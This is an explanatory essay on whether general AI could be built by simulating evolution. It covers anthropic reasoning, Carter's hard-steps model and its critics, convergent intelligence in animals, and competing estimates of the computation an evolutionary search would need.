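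Byrnes allowed for exceptions but said that, as far as he knew, none had led to state-of-the-art results. Oh and colleagues' 2025 learning rule has since achieved such results on Atari games. The rule is a neural network rather than a short formula, so it is also closer to the kind of opaque design that Byrnes thought a search could not produce. But no leading language model is known to learn by a rule that a search discovered.

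Researchers are now combining such searches with language models, as in *RLDISCOVER* (2026). Because these models were trained on text describing human-made algorithms, any success is weaker evidence against Byrnes.

### Where today's systems fit

Current systems have some of Byrnes's three ingredients, but the second is often hard to judge:

| System | Does a search find the program? | What does most of the design work? | Does the result work without the search? |
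|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Yes, through gradient descent | Disputed | Yes |
| Coding agent such as Codex | Yes for the model, but not for the wrapper | Disputed for the model; engineers for the wrapper | Yes |
| Agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes for the wrapper as well as the model | Disputed for the model; the search for the wrapper | Yes |
| The 2025 learning rule of Oh and colleagues | Yes | The search for the rule; people for the framework | Yes, though it only trains other systems |

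None of these systems is general AI, so none fully meets the third condition. The dispute about language models is over what counts as a learning algorithm. Byrnes means the training method, but commenters pointed out that GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights (the adjustable numbers in the network). Nobody programmed this ability directly. Byrnes's test is that a learning algorithm should understand a subject better after reading a book about it. GPT-3 could read a short article and answer questions about it.

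Byrnes answered that GPT-3 could combine ideas it already had but could not build many layers of new ones. He did not think a person could learn linear algebra without lasting changes in the brain, and he expected general AI to need continual changes to its weights. A commenter suggested that an AI system could write what it learned to an external memory instead, and both saw this as a central point of disagreement. Another commenter thought that weak progress in automated searches for learning algorithms meant only that the approach would need more computation, perhaps 10<sup>33</sup> operations instead of 10<sup>28</sup>.

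Coding agents have since shown that systems with fixed weights can do more than Byrnes's argument suggests. They complete long jobs and can keep notes in files as they work. But long-term memory was still a severe weakness in 2025, so it is still unclear whether general AI needs to keep changing its weights.

Another of Byrnes's claims has held up well. He argued that reasoning needs no special mechanism, and that a system could learn a chain of reasoning from rewards, just as it learns a sequence of actions. Developers now train language models this way. People choose the problems and the rewards, but many of the problem-solving strategies come from training, so this success also shifts some of the design work from people to the search.

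Byrnes's prediction that people would invent, understand and program the learning algorithm for general AI is still plausible, but people's role is shrinking as AI systems take over more of the research. These systems often work the way Byrnes expected engineers to, by forming a hypothesis, running a small test and studying the result. So he may be right that engineering will beat evolution-like search, even if AI systems do most of the engineering.

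## Whether intelligence was hard to evolve

Both versions of the evolutionary argument assume that human intelligence was not hard to evolve, but the existence of humans cannot prove this. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe where most planets with life develop human-level intelligence with one where only 1 in 10<sup>1000</sup> does. Observers in both universes would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet.

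This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only worlds containing observers get observed. Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, explains the problem with a mousetrap. Suppose wheat is disappearing from a barn, and the owner, who suspects either mice or rats, sets a trap and catches a mouse. The catch is almost no evidence against rats, because an ordinary mousetrap would hardly ever catch one. Similarly, the first planet that people could study was certain to have intelligent life on it.

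Many other traits are not subject to this bias. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* compares intelligence with the sonar some animals use to navigate. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would probably live on a planet without it. Its presence on Earth is therefore good evidence that it is not extremely hard to evolve, but the same inference does not work for human intelligence.

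### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this bias. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers in their reference class (such as "humans" or "intelligent beings"). Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), they should also, other things equal, treat their own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist.

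Shulman and Bostrom show the difference with an example called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person has a separate numbered room and knows how the experiment works. You then discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

Under SSA, heads and tails are equally likely before you learn your room number. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms then favours heads by a factor of 100, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads, but only 1% of people would be after tails. Under SIA, you start out thinking tails 100 times as likely, since tails creates 100 times as many people. Learning your room number favours heads by the same factor, so the odds end up even.

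| | Probability of heads before learning the room | Probability of heads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

To show the appeal of SIA, Shulman imagines a radio show that tosses a coin, then calls one telephone number if it lands heads or 100 numbers if it lands tails. Anyone who gets a call should think tails much more likely. The dispute is over whether existing is like getting a call, since people who get no call can notice that they weren't called, but nobody can observe their own nonexistence.

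The choice between SSA and SIA greatly affects what we can infer about how hard intelligence was to evolve. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, the bare fact that humans evolved is not evidence either way under SSA, because every member of the class would observe the same thing. Under SIA, it favours easy evolution by a factor of 10<sup>1000</sup>, because roughly that many times more planets would have observers like us if evolution were easy. Even if the biological evidence made hard evolution a trillion trillion times as likely, SIA would still favour easy evolution by 10<sup>976</sup> to 1.

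SIA does not favour the easiest possible evolution of intelligence. If intelligence always appeared early, few civilisations would be on a planet as old as Earth, and if it were very common, aliens might have settled here first. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA is compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not as rare as 1 in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets.

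Shulman describes this as "almost an a priori argument", since hardly any evidence about biology could change the answer. The same reasoning has consequences that many people find absurd. For example, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) adds that SIA would make it hard to refute a theory that every planet has a vast number of copies "on other planes". Some defenders of SIA accept such consequences and can therefore treat the premise about evolution as secure, but everyone else has to look for evidence in the history of life on Earth.

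### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability, is useful evidence about how hard intelligence was to evolve. Observers must find that intelligence evolved once among their own ancestors, but this selection effect does not guarantee that they will find clever animals on distant branches of the family tree.

| Animal | Last common ancestor with humans | Abilities |
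|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Memory, visual communication, tool use |
| Crows and ravens | About 300 million years ago | Making tools, hiding food from thieves by deception |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Tool use, a sense of number, recognising themselves in mirrors |

The common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Evolution thus produced learning, memory and tool use several times from a simple nervous system. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that these abilities were probably not the part of human evolution that required luck.

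The animals could still have inherited a trait that was unlikely to evolve from the same ancestors. Nervous systems appeared before the wormlike ancestor and, according to Shulman and Bostrom, evolved only once, so they might have been extremely hard to evolve. Some less obvious feature of early nerve cells might also have made large brains possible. Similarly, eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had.

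Lineages can also benefit from the same luck after they separate. An asteroid impact 66 million years ago killed off the large dinosaurs. If those dinosaurs had been preventing cleverer land animals from evolving, the intelligence of crows, elephants and humans would all depend on that one accident. Octopuses are better evidence on this point, because they evolved in the sea, where the competition was different.

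Research on birds helps show how independent these brains are. The pallium is the upper part of the forebrain and includes the cortex in mammals. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* reports that the pallium has layers in mammals and reptiles but consists of clusters of cells in birds. *Conscious birds* (2025) qualifies this. It describes an imaging method that maps the direction of individual nerve fibres and revealed layers, columns and repeated small circuits in bird brains, much as in mammalian cortex. However, birds have this structure only in the areas that process the senses.

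Birds and mammals also have circuits made partly of different cells. *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL* reports that most types of inhibitory neuron, which dampen activity in other cells, are shared by birds, reptiles and mammals. The excitatory neurons of the pallium, which pass signals on, have diverged. This combination suggests that similar circuits can evolve in different ways, which makes it less likely that human brains depend on one very lucky arrangement.

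But the shared inhibitory cells were inherited, so their origin could have depended on early luck that later repeated evolution would not reveal. Some of the wiring may be even older. *Multimodality in the Collicular Pathway* discusses evidence that lampreys, a group of jawless fish, have a prototype of the main visual pathway in mammals. Biologists still disagree about which regions of the pallium correspond in different animals, so they cannot yet say exactly how much evolved twice.

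None of these animals can do science or build computers. The methods their brains use might not scale up to human intelligence, just as a chess program cannot easily learn other tasks. Shulman therefore sees three possibilities: human intelligence evolves fairly easily, the step from crow or chimpanzee intelligence to human intelligence was hard, or the common ancestor had an unusually extensible type of brain.

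Only one species on Earth has reached human-level intelligence, which is weak evidence that evolving it required a hard step. Humans took over the niche for clever tool users and may have helped drive their closest relatives, such as the Neanderthals, to extinction. If the first such species usually prevents a second, most civilisations will be alone on their planet even if intelligence is easy to evolve.

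### Carter's argument from timing

Carter noticed that civilisation appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. A star's lifespan depends on nuclear physics and gravity, while the pace of evolution depends on biology. He saw no reason why such different processes should take a similar length of time.

He compared the time that intelligence typically needs to evolve with the time that a planet remains habitable. Nobody could calculate the evolutionary time from biology, so it might be much shorter than the habitable time, much longer, or about the same. He considered a close match unlikely in advance. For example, if the evolutionary time could be anywhere from a million to 10<sup>18</sup> years, with each factor of ten equally likely, the chance that it lies between one and ten billion years is only one in twelve.

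If intelligence typically evolved in much less time than a planet stays habitable, people should have appeared when Earth was young. They appeared late, so Carter concluded that intelligence typically takes much longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. Most planets would then become uninhabitable before intelligence evolved, and on the few where it did evolve, it would usually appear late, as it did on Earth. He inferred that civilisations like ours are extremely rare.

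The argument depends heavily on its assumption that the timescales of evolution and the Sun are unrelated. It also assumes that nothing delayed the appearance of humans on a planet where intelligence would otherwise have evolved quickly. Geologists have since disputed both assumptions, as discussed below.

### Hard steps and the locks

Carter explained the slowness of evolution with a small number of hard steps, evolutionary transitions that are each expected to take longer than the planet stays habitable. Because of the selection effect, the hardest of these steps are expected to have taken no longer on Earth than the other hard steps.

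Shulman and Bostrom quote an illustration by Robin Hanson in which someone has to open five locks by trial and error, without remembering which combinations have failed. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials of ten numbers each, and take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open. Anyone who saw a typical set of times could guess which lock was which.

Now suppose that each person has only one hour to open all five locks, and that we hear only about the successes. In Hanson's example of a success, the times are about 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easiest locks are still recognisable, but the other three took about the same time, although their averages differ by up to a factor of 100. Even a lock with an average time of a million years would take only about 0.2 or 0.3 hours in a successful attempt.

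The same reasoning applies to planets. If a step has a constant small chance of happening each year, its chance of happening by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*. The chance that *n* such steps all happen by then is proportional to *t<sup>n</sup>*. Let *t*<sub>e</sub> be the time that intelligence took to evolve on Earth and *t*<sub>0</sub> the whole habitable period. Then, given that all the steps finish within the habitable period,

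chance that they finish by *t*<sub>e</sub> = (*t*<sub>e</sub>/*t*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The unknown difficulties of the steps cancel out, so we can use the formula without knowing the biology. In *New Hard Steps Results*, Hanson restates the result by treating the times of the steps as *n* points scattered uniformly at random along the habitable period. The formula gives the chance that all of them fall before *t*<sub>e</sub>. The average gap between neighbouring points, and the average time left after the last one, is *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*n* + 1).

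With *t*<sub>e</sub> = 4.5 billion years and *t*<sub>0</sub> = 5.6 billion years, the results are:

| Number of hard steps | Chance of finishing as early as Earth did | Average time left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.8 billion years |
| 4 | 42% | 1.1 billion years |
| 7 | 22% | 0.7 billion years |
| 14 | 5% | 0.4 billion years |
| 100 | About 3 in 10 billion | 0.06 billion years |

The figure for seven steps is close to the 21% that Hanson calculated in 1998. Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left, which fits four steps best, but the table shows that this is only weak evidence for four steps over seven. It is much stronger evidence against dozens or hundreds of hard steps, because the last of them would probably have happened just before Earth became uninhabitable.

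The estimated number of hard steps depends on how long Earth can support life. In 1983 Carter assumed that life could continue for as long as the Sun burned steadily, and concluded that there had been only one or two hard steps. After climate models cut the remaining time to about a billion years, he raised his estimate, as the title of *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) suggests. If life instead has 1.9 billion years left, near the top of current estimates, the chance for seven steps falls to about 8%. Disasters can undo some steps, and Shulman and Bostrom note that planets succeed more often if they pass such steps quickly, so there could have been more of them than the formula suggests.

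For AI, the dates of the hard steps matter more than their number. Suppose there were seven, and the last one completed human intelligence. The other six would then be scattered at random over the previous 4.5 billion years, and the chance that any of them fell in the 6 million years since the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees would be about 0.8%. This calculation leaves out the last step, which could easily have fallen in that time. The model therefore allows for one hard step between apes and humans but makes a long series of them very unlikely.

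It is also less informative about the whole history of brains. The same calculation gives a 58% chance of at least one further hard step in the last 600 million years, roughly the period since the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses. Narrowing that estimate requires the evidence from clever animals.

### How rare intelligent life might be

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned Carter's argument into a Bayesian calculation. They considered up to four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells (eukaryotes), sexual reproduction, and human intelligence. They first allowed the expected time of each transition to be anything from a few minutes to 10<sup>19</sup> years, with every factor of ten equally likely. They then updated these probabilities using dates from the fossil record, and corrected for the fact that people could only observe a planet where every transition had succeeded.

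The results give the probability that an Earth-like planet has a reasonable chance of producing intelligence in time:

| Transitions considered | Chance above 1%, before the data | Chance above 1%, after the data | Chance above 1 in 10<sup>24</sup>, after the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 68% |
| Life, eukaryotes and intelligence | 27% | 0.2% | 30% |
| All four | 18% | 0.03% | 11% |

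With all four transitions, the analysis gives an 89% probability that the chance is below 1 in 10<sup>24</sup>, which would probably make humans the only civilisation in the observable universe. This is largely because the dates rule out most of the fast rates. But as with the locks, the dates don't show whether a transition was slow or almost impossible, so how much of the remaining probability goes to extreme rarity depends on the upper limit of 10<sup>19</sup> years.

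Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far this limit would have to fall to change the result. With three transitions, it would have to fall to about 40 billion years for the analysis to give a 10% probability that the chance of intelligence evolving is better than one in ten. They regard such a low limit as unrealistic, because a transition might need a rare combination of many separate changes. Discovering a second, independent origin of life or adopting SIA would also change the result.

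Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' conclusion is much less discouraging for AI than it sounds. Engineers do not have to create life, complex cells or sex before they can build an intelligent program. If one of those transitions was the nearly impossible one, intelligent life could be extremely rare even though brains improve easily once they exist. The evolutionary argument is in trouble if the nearly impossible transition was the last one, to intelligence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention that language may have arisen suddenly from a specific combination of genetic variants that gave no advantage separately. Other researchers think that language developed gradually under natural selection, as eyes did, and the dates do not show which view is right.

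### Did Earth's environment set the pace?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps. They argue that humans came late because Earth became suitable for them late. People need an atmosphere with more than half of today's oxygen, and open fires need nearly 90%. Oxygen became reliably high enough only about 400 million years ago, more than 90% of the way through Earth's history so far. Microbes that produce oxygen through photosynthesis made this rise possible, and once they had evolved, it may have needed little luck.

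Supporters of the hard-steps view usually point out that transitions such as the origin of eukaryotes happened only once. Mills and colleagues give reasons why a likely event might still appear unique. The first lineage to succeed may take all the resources, or change the environment so that nothing else can repeat the step. Other lineages may also have succeeded and then died out without leaving recognisable traces.

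Their example is how complex cells acquired photosynthesis by absorbing bacteria. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, more than a billion years ago, in the ancestors of algae and plants. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If such a small group had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know.

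Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. They suggest testing it against their own account by looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of Earth-like planets around other stars. If their account is right, oxygen should be common in those atmospheres.

Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that any single transition might have waited for the right environment, but that the proposal doesn't explain wider patterns. The major transitions were spread fairly evenly over Earth's history, and the typical gap between them is similar to the time Earth has left. He thinks this would be a remarkable coincidence if there were no hard steps. He also thinks that if intelligence evolves easily, something else must explain why no alien civilisations are visible.

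The even spacing is weaker evidence than it may seem, because gaps between hard steps should have the same average length but vary a lot individually. With five hard steps, about 35% of gaps should be less than half the average. Mills and colleagues found gaps of 0.5 to 1.4 billion years for five candidate steps, which fits the model but isn't strong evidence for it. Mills and colleagues have more difficulty explaining the remaining habitable time, because there is no obvious reason for geological change on Earth to keep pace with the ageing of the Sun.

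The two accounts can also be combined. Hanson notes that if environmental delays used up part of Earth's history, the hard-steps formula applies to the time that was left. If the period suitable for humans began 400 million years ago and will end a billion years from now, humans appeared 29% of the way through it. The chance of humans appearing this early would be 29% with one hard step in that period, 8% with two and 2% with three. If Mills and colleagues are right about oxygen, few hard steps can have happened since it rose, a period that includes much of the development of large brains.

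### The effect on compute estimates

The evolution anchor is an estimate of the computation needed for general AI, based on the computation done by all nervous systems in evolutionary history. It is a safe upper limit only if evolution would usually produce intelligence with that much computation, as it did on Earth. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a million with that amount, a simulation using the same amount would almost certainly fail. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people might then have to simulate evolution on vast numbers of planets, which could raise the requirement by many orders of magnitude.

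Multiplying the anchor by the number of planets is too pessimistic if there were several hard steps. One long simulation is more efficient than many short ones because it keeps each success while it searches for the next. If the chance of success grows as *t<sup>n</sup>*, where *n* is the number of hard steps, a planet with a chance of 10<sup>−20</sup> needs about 10<sup>20/*n*</sup> times as long to have a good chance. That is 100 times as long with ten hard steps, ten billion times with two, and 10<sup>20</sup> times with one.

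Hard steps that came before nervous systems do not count here, since people can start a simulation with artificial nerve cells. If all the hard steps were that early, the anchor needs no correction. The worst case is a single, extremely unlikely step on the way to human intelligence, because the correction is then largest and the timing evidence puts no limit on it. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes how this could have happened, with an essential part of human intelligence appearing through sheer luck and ordinary natural selection then adapting the rest of the brain to it.

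People running a simulation could get around such a step. They could save the population just before it and rerun only the stage that failed, which would take far less computation than starting again from the first nervous systems. They could also design the missing part themselves. Shulman points out that fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission are hard for evolution but fairly easy for modern engineers, who can use theory and plan ahead.

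Progress in AI is also evidence about these obstacles, and it avoids the selection effect. Every civilisation must find that its own intelligence evolved, but it need not have programs that can hold a conversation or write software. Each human ability that engineers reproduce with far less computation than evolution used leaves fewer places where a hard step could block them. A hard step could still lie in the abilities that AI systems lack, such as reliable long-term memory.

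## How much computation simulated evolution would need

Even if every step from the first nervous systems to human brains was reasonably likely, a simulation would still need enough computing power to repeat evolution's work, or a good way to shorten it. Estimates measure the total computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and computing speed in FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second. The figures are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

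### Counting nervous systems

Shulman and Bostrom started from the number of neurons alive at one time. They preferred this to counting animals because most of the computation in an evolutionary search usually goes into testing variants, and a test of intelligence probably has to simulate a brain as it develops, learns and thinks.

Shulman and Bostrom based their count mainly on insects. If all 10<sup>19</sup> insects had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, there would be 10<sup>24</sup> insect neurons. This estimate is deliberately high, since many small insects may have only a few thousand neurons each. Shulman and Bostrom then multiplied it by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10<sup>25</sup>. Humans hardly affect the total, because before agriculture there were fewer than ten million people, with fewer than 10<sup>18</sup> neurons between them.

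They imagined simulating a billion years of evolution in one year, so the computer has to run a billion times faster than nature:

FLOP/s needed = 10<sup>25</sup> neurons × FLOP/s per neuron × 10<sup>9</sup>.

The middle term depends on how much detail the simulation includes:

| How the simulation treats neurons | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the whole simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as single units | 1 to 10 | 10<sup>34</sup> to 10<sup>35</sup> |
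| Very simple individual neurons | 1,000 | 10<sup>37</sup> |
| Neurons with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10<sup>40</sup> |
| Neurons divided into many parts | 10<sup>9</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> |

Shulman and Bostrom report a range of 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP/s. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one should be about 10<sup>34</sup>. A figure of 10<sup>31</sup> would mean that each neuron needs only one operation every thousand seconds, so it looks like a mistake.

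The correction strengthens Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that a century of progress at the rate of the time would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer then did 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, it would take almost exactly a century to reach 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP/s and about 120 years to reach 10<sup>34</sup>.

Cotra made the best-known estimate in 2020, while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She wanted to know when people could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her draft report compared several "biological anchors", estimates of the computation needed, based on biology. According to a summary by the research organisation Epoch AI, the anchors based on one human life, the genome or the brain's processing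 power range from about 10<sup>28</sup> to 10<sup>37</sup> FLOP. The evolution anchor is the largest, and she gave it a weight of 10%.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere quotes her calculation in full (Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*). Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, which she rounded to 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. For the computation done in each second, she assumed a population of 10<sup>21</sup> animals that each do as much as a nematode, a tiny worm, at about 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP/s. Together they do 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s, so

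10<sup>16</sup> seconds × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s = 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP.

Estimates of the nematode population range from 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup>, so this input could move the result by a factor of ten in either direction. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s each, the people alive today do nearly as much computation as all the nematodes. Cotra left people out because there were far fewer of them for almost all of evolutionary history.

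### Converting a rate into a total

Shulman and Bostrom's figure is a speed (FLOP/s) and Cotra's is a total amount of computation (FLOP), so they can't be compared directly. A year has about 3.2 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so a computer that does 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP/s for a year does about 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, only three times Cotra's figure. The most detailed simulation in the table needs about 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> FLOP. Doing Cotra's 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP in a year would take about 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP/s.

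The close agreement at the low end is partly luck. Cotra's figure works out to roughly 30 FLOP/s per neuron for a well-studied species of nematode with about 300 neurons, while the least detailed simulation in the table needs as little as 1 FLOP/s per neuron. At Cotra's rate, simulating Shulman and Bostrom's 10<sup>25</sup> neurons would take about 10<sup>43</sup> FLOP.

Even with enough total computation, the simulation might not finish in a year, because each generation has to come after the one before. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year means running a billion times faster than nature, so each simulated millisecond has to pass in a trillionth of a second. Computer chips take roughly half a billionth of a second to complete a basic cycle. If the simulation updates each neuron once per simulated millisecond, and manages one update per cycle, the billion years would take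 about 500 years to simulate. More chips would let people simulate more animals at once, but would not shorten this time. A practical search would therefore need fewer generations or shorter lives than natural evolution had.

### What could lower the figure

Natural selection acts on every trait that affects survival and reproduction, and the drawbacks of greater intelligence often outweigh its benefits. A larger brain uses more energy and can take longer to mature. Where animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineers could design an environment that rewards abstract reasoning and problem-solving directly, with tests that gradually become harder. Such an environment would also help populations stuck at a point where every small change made them worse.

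Engineers could avoid other waste too. Much of natural selection goes into contests between parasites and immune systems, which a simulation could leave out. The same fatal mutations also keep recurring in nature. A program could record failed changes and avoid similar ones, or use a language model to propose better ones, as AlphaEvolve does.

A simulation can also skip most of biology. Evolution had to produce the molecules that supply cells with energy, but computers run on electricity. More than 10<sup>30</sup> bacteria and similar single-celled organisms are alive today, and none of them has a neuron, so a simulation can leave them out. But both estimates count only nervous systems, so they already include this reduction, and subtracting it again would count it twice.

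These estimates count the nervous systems of every animal, most of which belonged to branches that never led to humans. Skipping those branches would save a great deal of computation, but people would need to know in advance which ones to skip.

Shorter tests could save more computation. If a creature lives for 30 days but one minute is enough to tell whether it is cleverer than its rivals, testing it for only that minute cuts the computation by a factor of 43,200, or 4.6 orders of magnitude. This works best for abilities a creature has from the start. If the search has to find a good method of learning, each candidate needs time to learn, and Byrnes expected a single such test to take weeks or months.

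Shulman and Bostrom thought that such measures could save many orders of magnitude, but found no basis for saying how many. They wrote that the savings "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". The practical meaning depends on the starting point:

| Saving | From Cotra's 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP | From the most detailed simulation, 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 orders of magnitude | 10<sup>36</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>46</sup> |
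| 10 orders of magnitude | 10<sup>31</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> |
| 25 orders of magnitude | 10<sup>16</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

A modern AI chip does about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, so it would finish 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP in ten seconds. Researchers have run far larger evolutionary searches without producing general AI, so no method they have tried reduces Cotra's figure by anything like 25 orders of magnitude. A reduction that large is more plausible when starting from the estimate for the most detailed simulation, because much of it could come from using simpler neurons. Cotra assumed better algorithms could reduce the evolution anchor by at most five orders of magnitude.

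Every shortcut could also remove something the search needs. Leaving out parasites and predators saves computation, but competition between species may be part of the reason larger brains were an advantage. A fixed series of intelligence tests rewards only the abilities its designers thought of, and progress may stop once the creatures pass the last test. If the simulated world is too simple, the creatures may never get far beyond the abilities people built in at the start.

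People could find out whether the shortcuts work only by running the shortened search. If it failed, they might not know which shortcut caused the failure, and they would have to try other versions or put some of the detail back, either of which would use up part of the computation saved. It is therefore unsafe to estimate the savings one by one and multiply them together, because each shortcut can reduce the chance of success as well as the work.

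### What could raise it

Sempere objects that Cotra counted the neurons but left out the environment they respond to. A program that plays Go has to keep track of the board as well as calculate its moves. Similarly, a simulation of evolution has to compute what each animal sees and touches, and what happens when it acts, in order to determine which neurons fire.

Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected this and other criticisms. The published totals differ by almost 20 orders of magnitude:

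| What the estimate covers | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Sunlight, turned into computation as efficiently as the human body does it | 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> |
| Sunlight, turned into computation as efficiently as the human brain does it | 6 × 10<sup>40</sup> |
| Nervous systems only (Cotra) | 10<sup>41</sup> |
| Nervous systems and a simple virtual world | 10<sup>41</sup> |
| Sunlight, turned into computation at the limit set by physics | 10<sup>45</sup> |
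| Nervous systems, with an allowance for good luck on Earth | 10<sup>41</sup> to 10<sup>47</sup> |
| Every atom in living things and their surroundings | 10<sup>60</sup> |

The simple virtual world adds little to the total. Sempere estimates that the computer game *Minecraft* needs about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s, so running one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds takes 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a tiny fraction of 10<sup>41</sup>. But one copy of the game could not hold 10<sup>21</sup> worms. At the other extreme, he mentions a £1.2 billion supercomputer built just to simulate the atmosphere, and simulating a whole living planet would need much more.

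Cotra estimates that animals' nervous systems perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s in total. Earth's surface is about 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> square metres, so that is 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s per square metre. Doubling this would be enough to run a separate copy of *Minecraft* for every patch five metres square, and a factor of two makes no real difference to such a rough estimate. If every worm needed its own copy, the total for the whole simulation would rise to 5 × 10<sup>48</sup> FLOP. How much computation the environment adds therefore depends mainly on how much detail the smallest animals need, and people might be able to leave most of those animals out.

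Misha Yagudin, whom Sempere consulted, similarly said that an environment that adds 10% to the estimate is within its precision, one that multiplies it by ten makes it a mistake, and one that multiplies it by 10<sup>10</sup> is "a disaster".

In a review of Cotra's report, summarised by Ahuja and Schmidt, Jennifer Lin named three things that a rerun of evolution would need besides neurons: a complex environment like Earth's, a range of possible brain designs as wide as the one evolution explored, and bodies with senses and a means of acting, so that the environment can affect which brains survive. Judging by the state of virtual reality, Lin did not expect the technology to be an obstacle, but she thought the environment could take up a significant share of the computation. She gave no figure. If the share were 90%, the total would be ten times Cotra's estimate.

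Cotra had considered the problem and thought the brains would probably still take most of the computation. Programs that play video games use roughly as much computation as the games themselves, and larger brains can learn more from the same game. For systems that work with text or mathematics, the environment takes almost no computation. These examples support her view for AI in general, but they are weaker evidence about an evolutionary search, where the environment may have to keep presenting new problems for millions of generations.

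Ahuja and Schmidt tried to measure how much computation simulating the environment would take, but gave up. Nature did not produce its environment by calculation, so there are no operations to count. Existing simulations involve far fewer interactions than a living planet, and Ahuja and Schmidt could not tell how the computation required would grow with the size of the simulation. They also considered looking for the smallest world that could produce intelligence, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the anchor, because the estimate would then depend on guesses about what evolution needed instead of evidence about what it used.

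The largest figure in the table comes from *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, by the blogger meanderingmoose, who argues that the count should not single out neurons. When a child learns, changes in the brain make the child more capable. Evolution, however, changes DNA, and an animal's thinking affects its descendants' DNA only by helping it survive and reproduce. A heartbeat or a change in the weather can do the same. The blogger therefore counts atoms, assuming 10<sup>28</sup> per person and 10<sup>10</sup> people, then multiplying by a million to include other life and its surroundings. At one operation per atom per second for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, the total is 10<sup>60</sup> FLOP. The essay gives 10<sup>70</sup>, but Ahuja and Schmidt list the correct product.

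Even 10<sup>60</sup> is too low for a real simulation at this level. Programs that simulate molecules usually advance in steps of about 10<sup>−15</sup> seconds, which would raise the total to at least 10<sup>75</sup>. Natural selection does depend on much more than neurons, as the argument says, but a simulation does not have to copy the rest atom by atom. If a heart matters only because it can fail, a program can replace it with a single probability of failure. Shulman and Bostrom likewise doubted that the environment most like nature would be the best one for evolving intelligence.

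The estimates based on sunlight are meant to set an upper limit on how much computation could have happened on Earth. Ege Erdil converted the energy that Earth receives from the Sun into operations using Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Ahuja and Schmidt instead used the lower efficiency of the human brain and body, and proposed 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP as a better upper limit than Cotra's figure.

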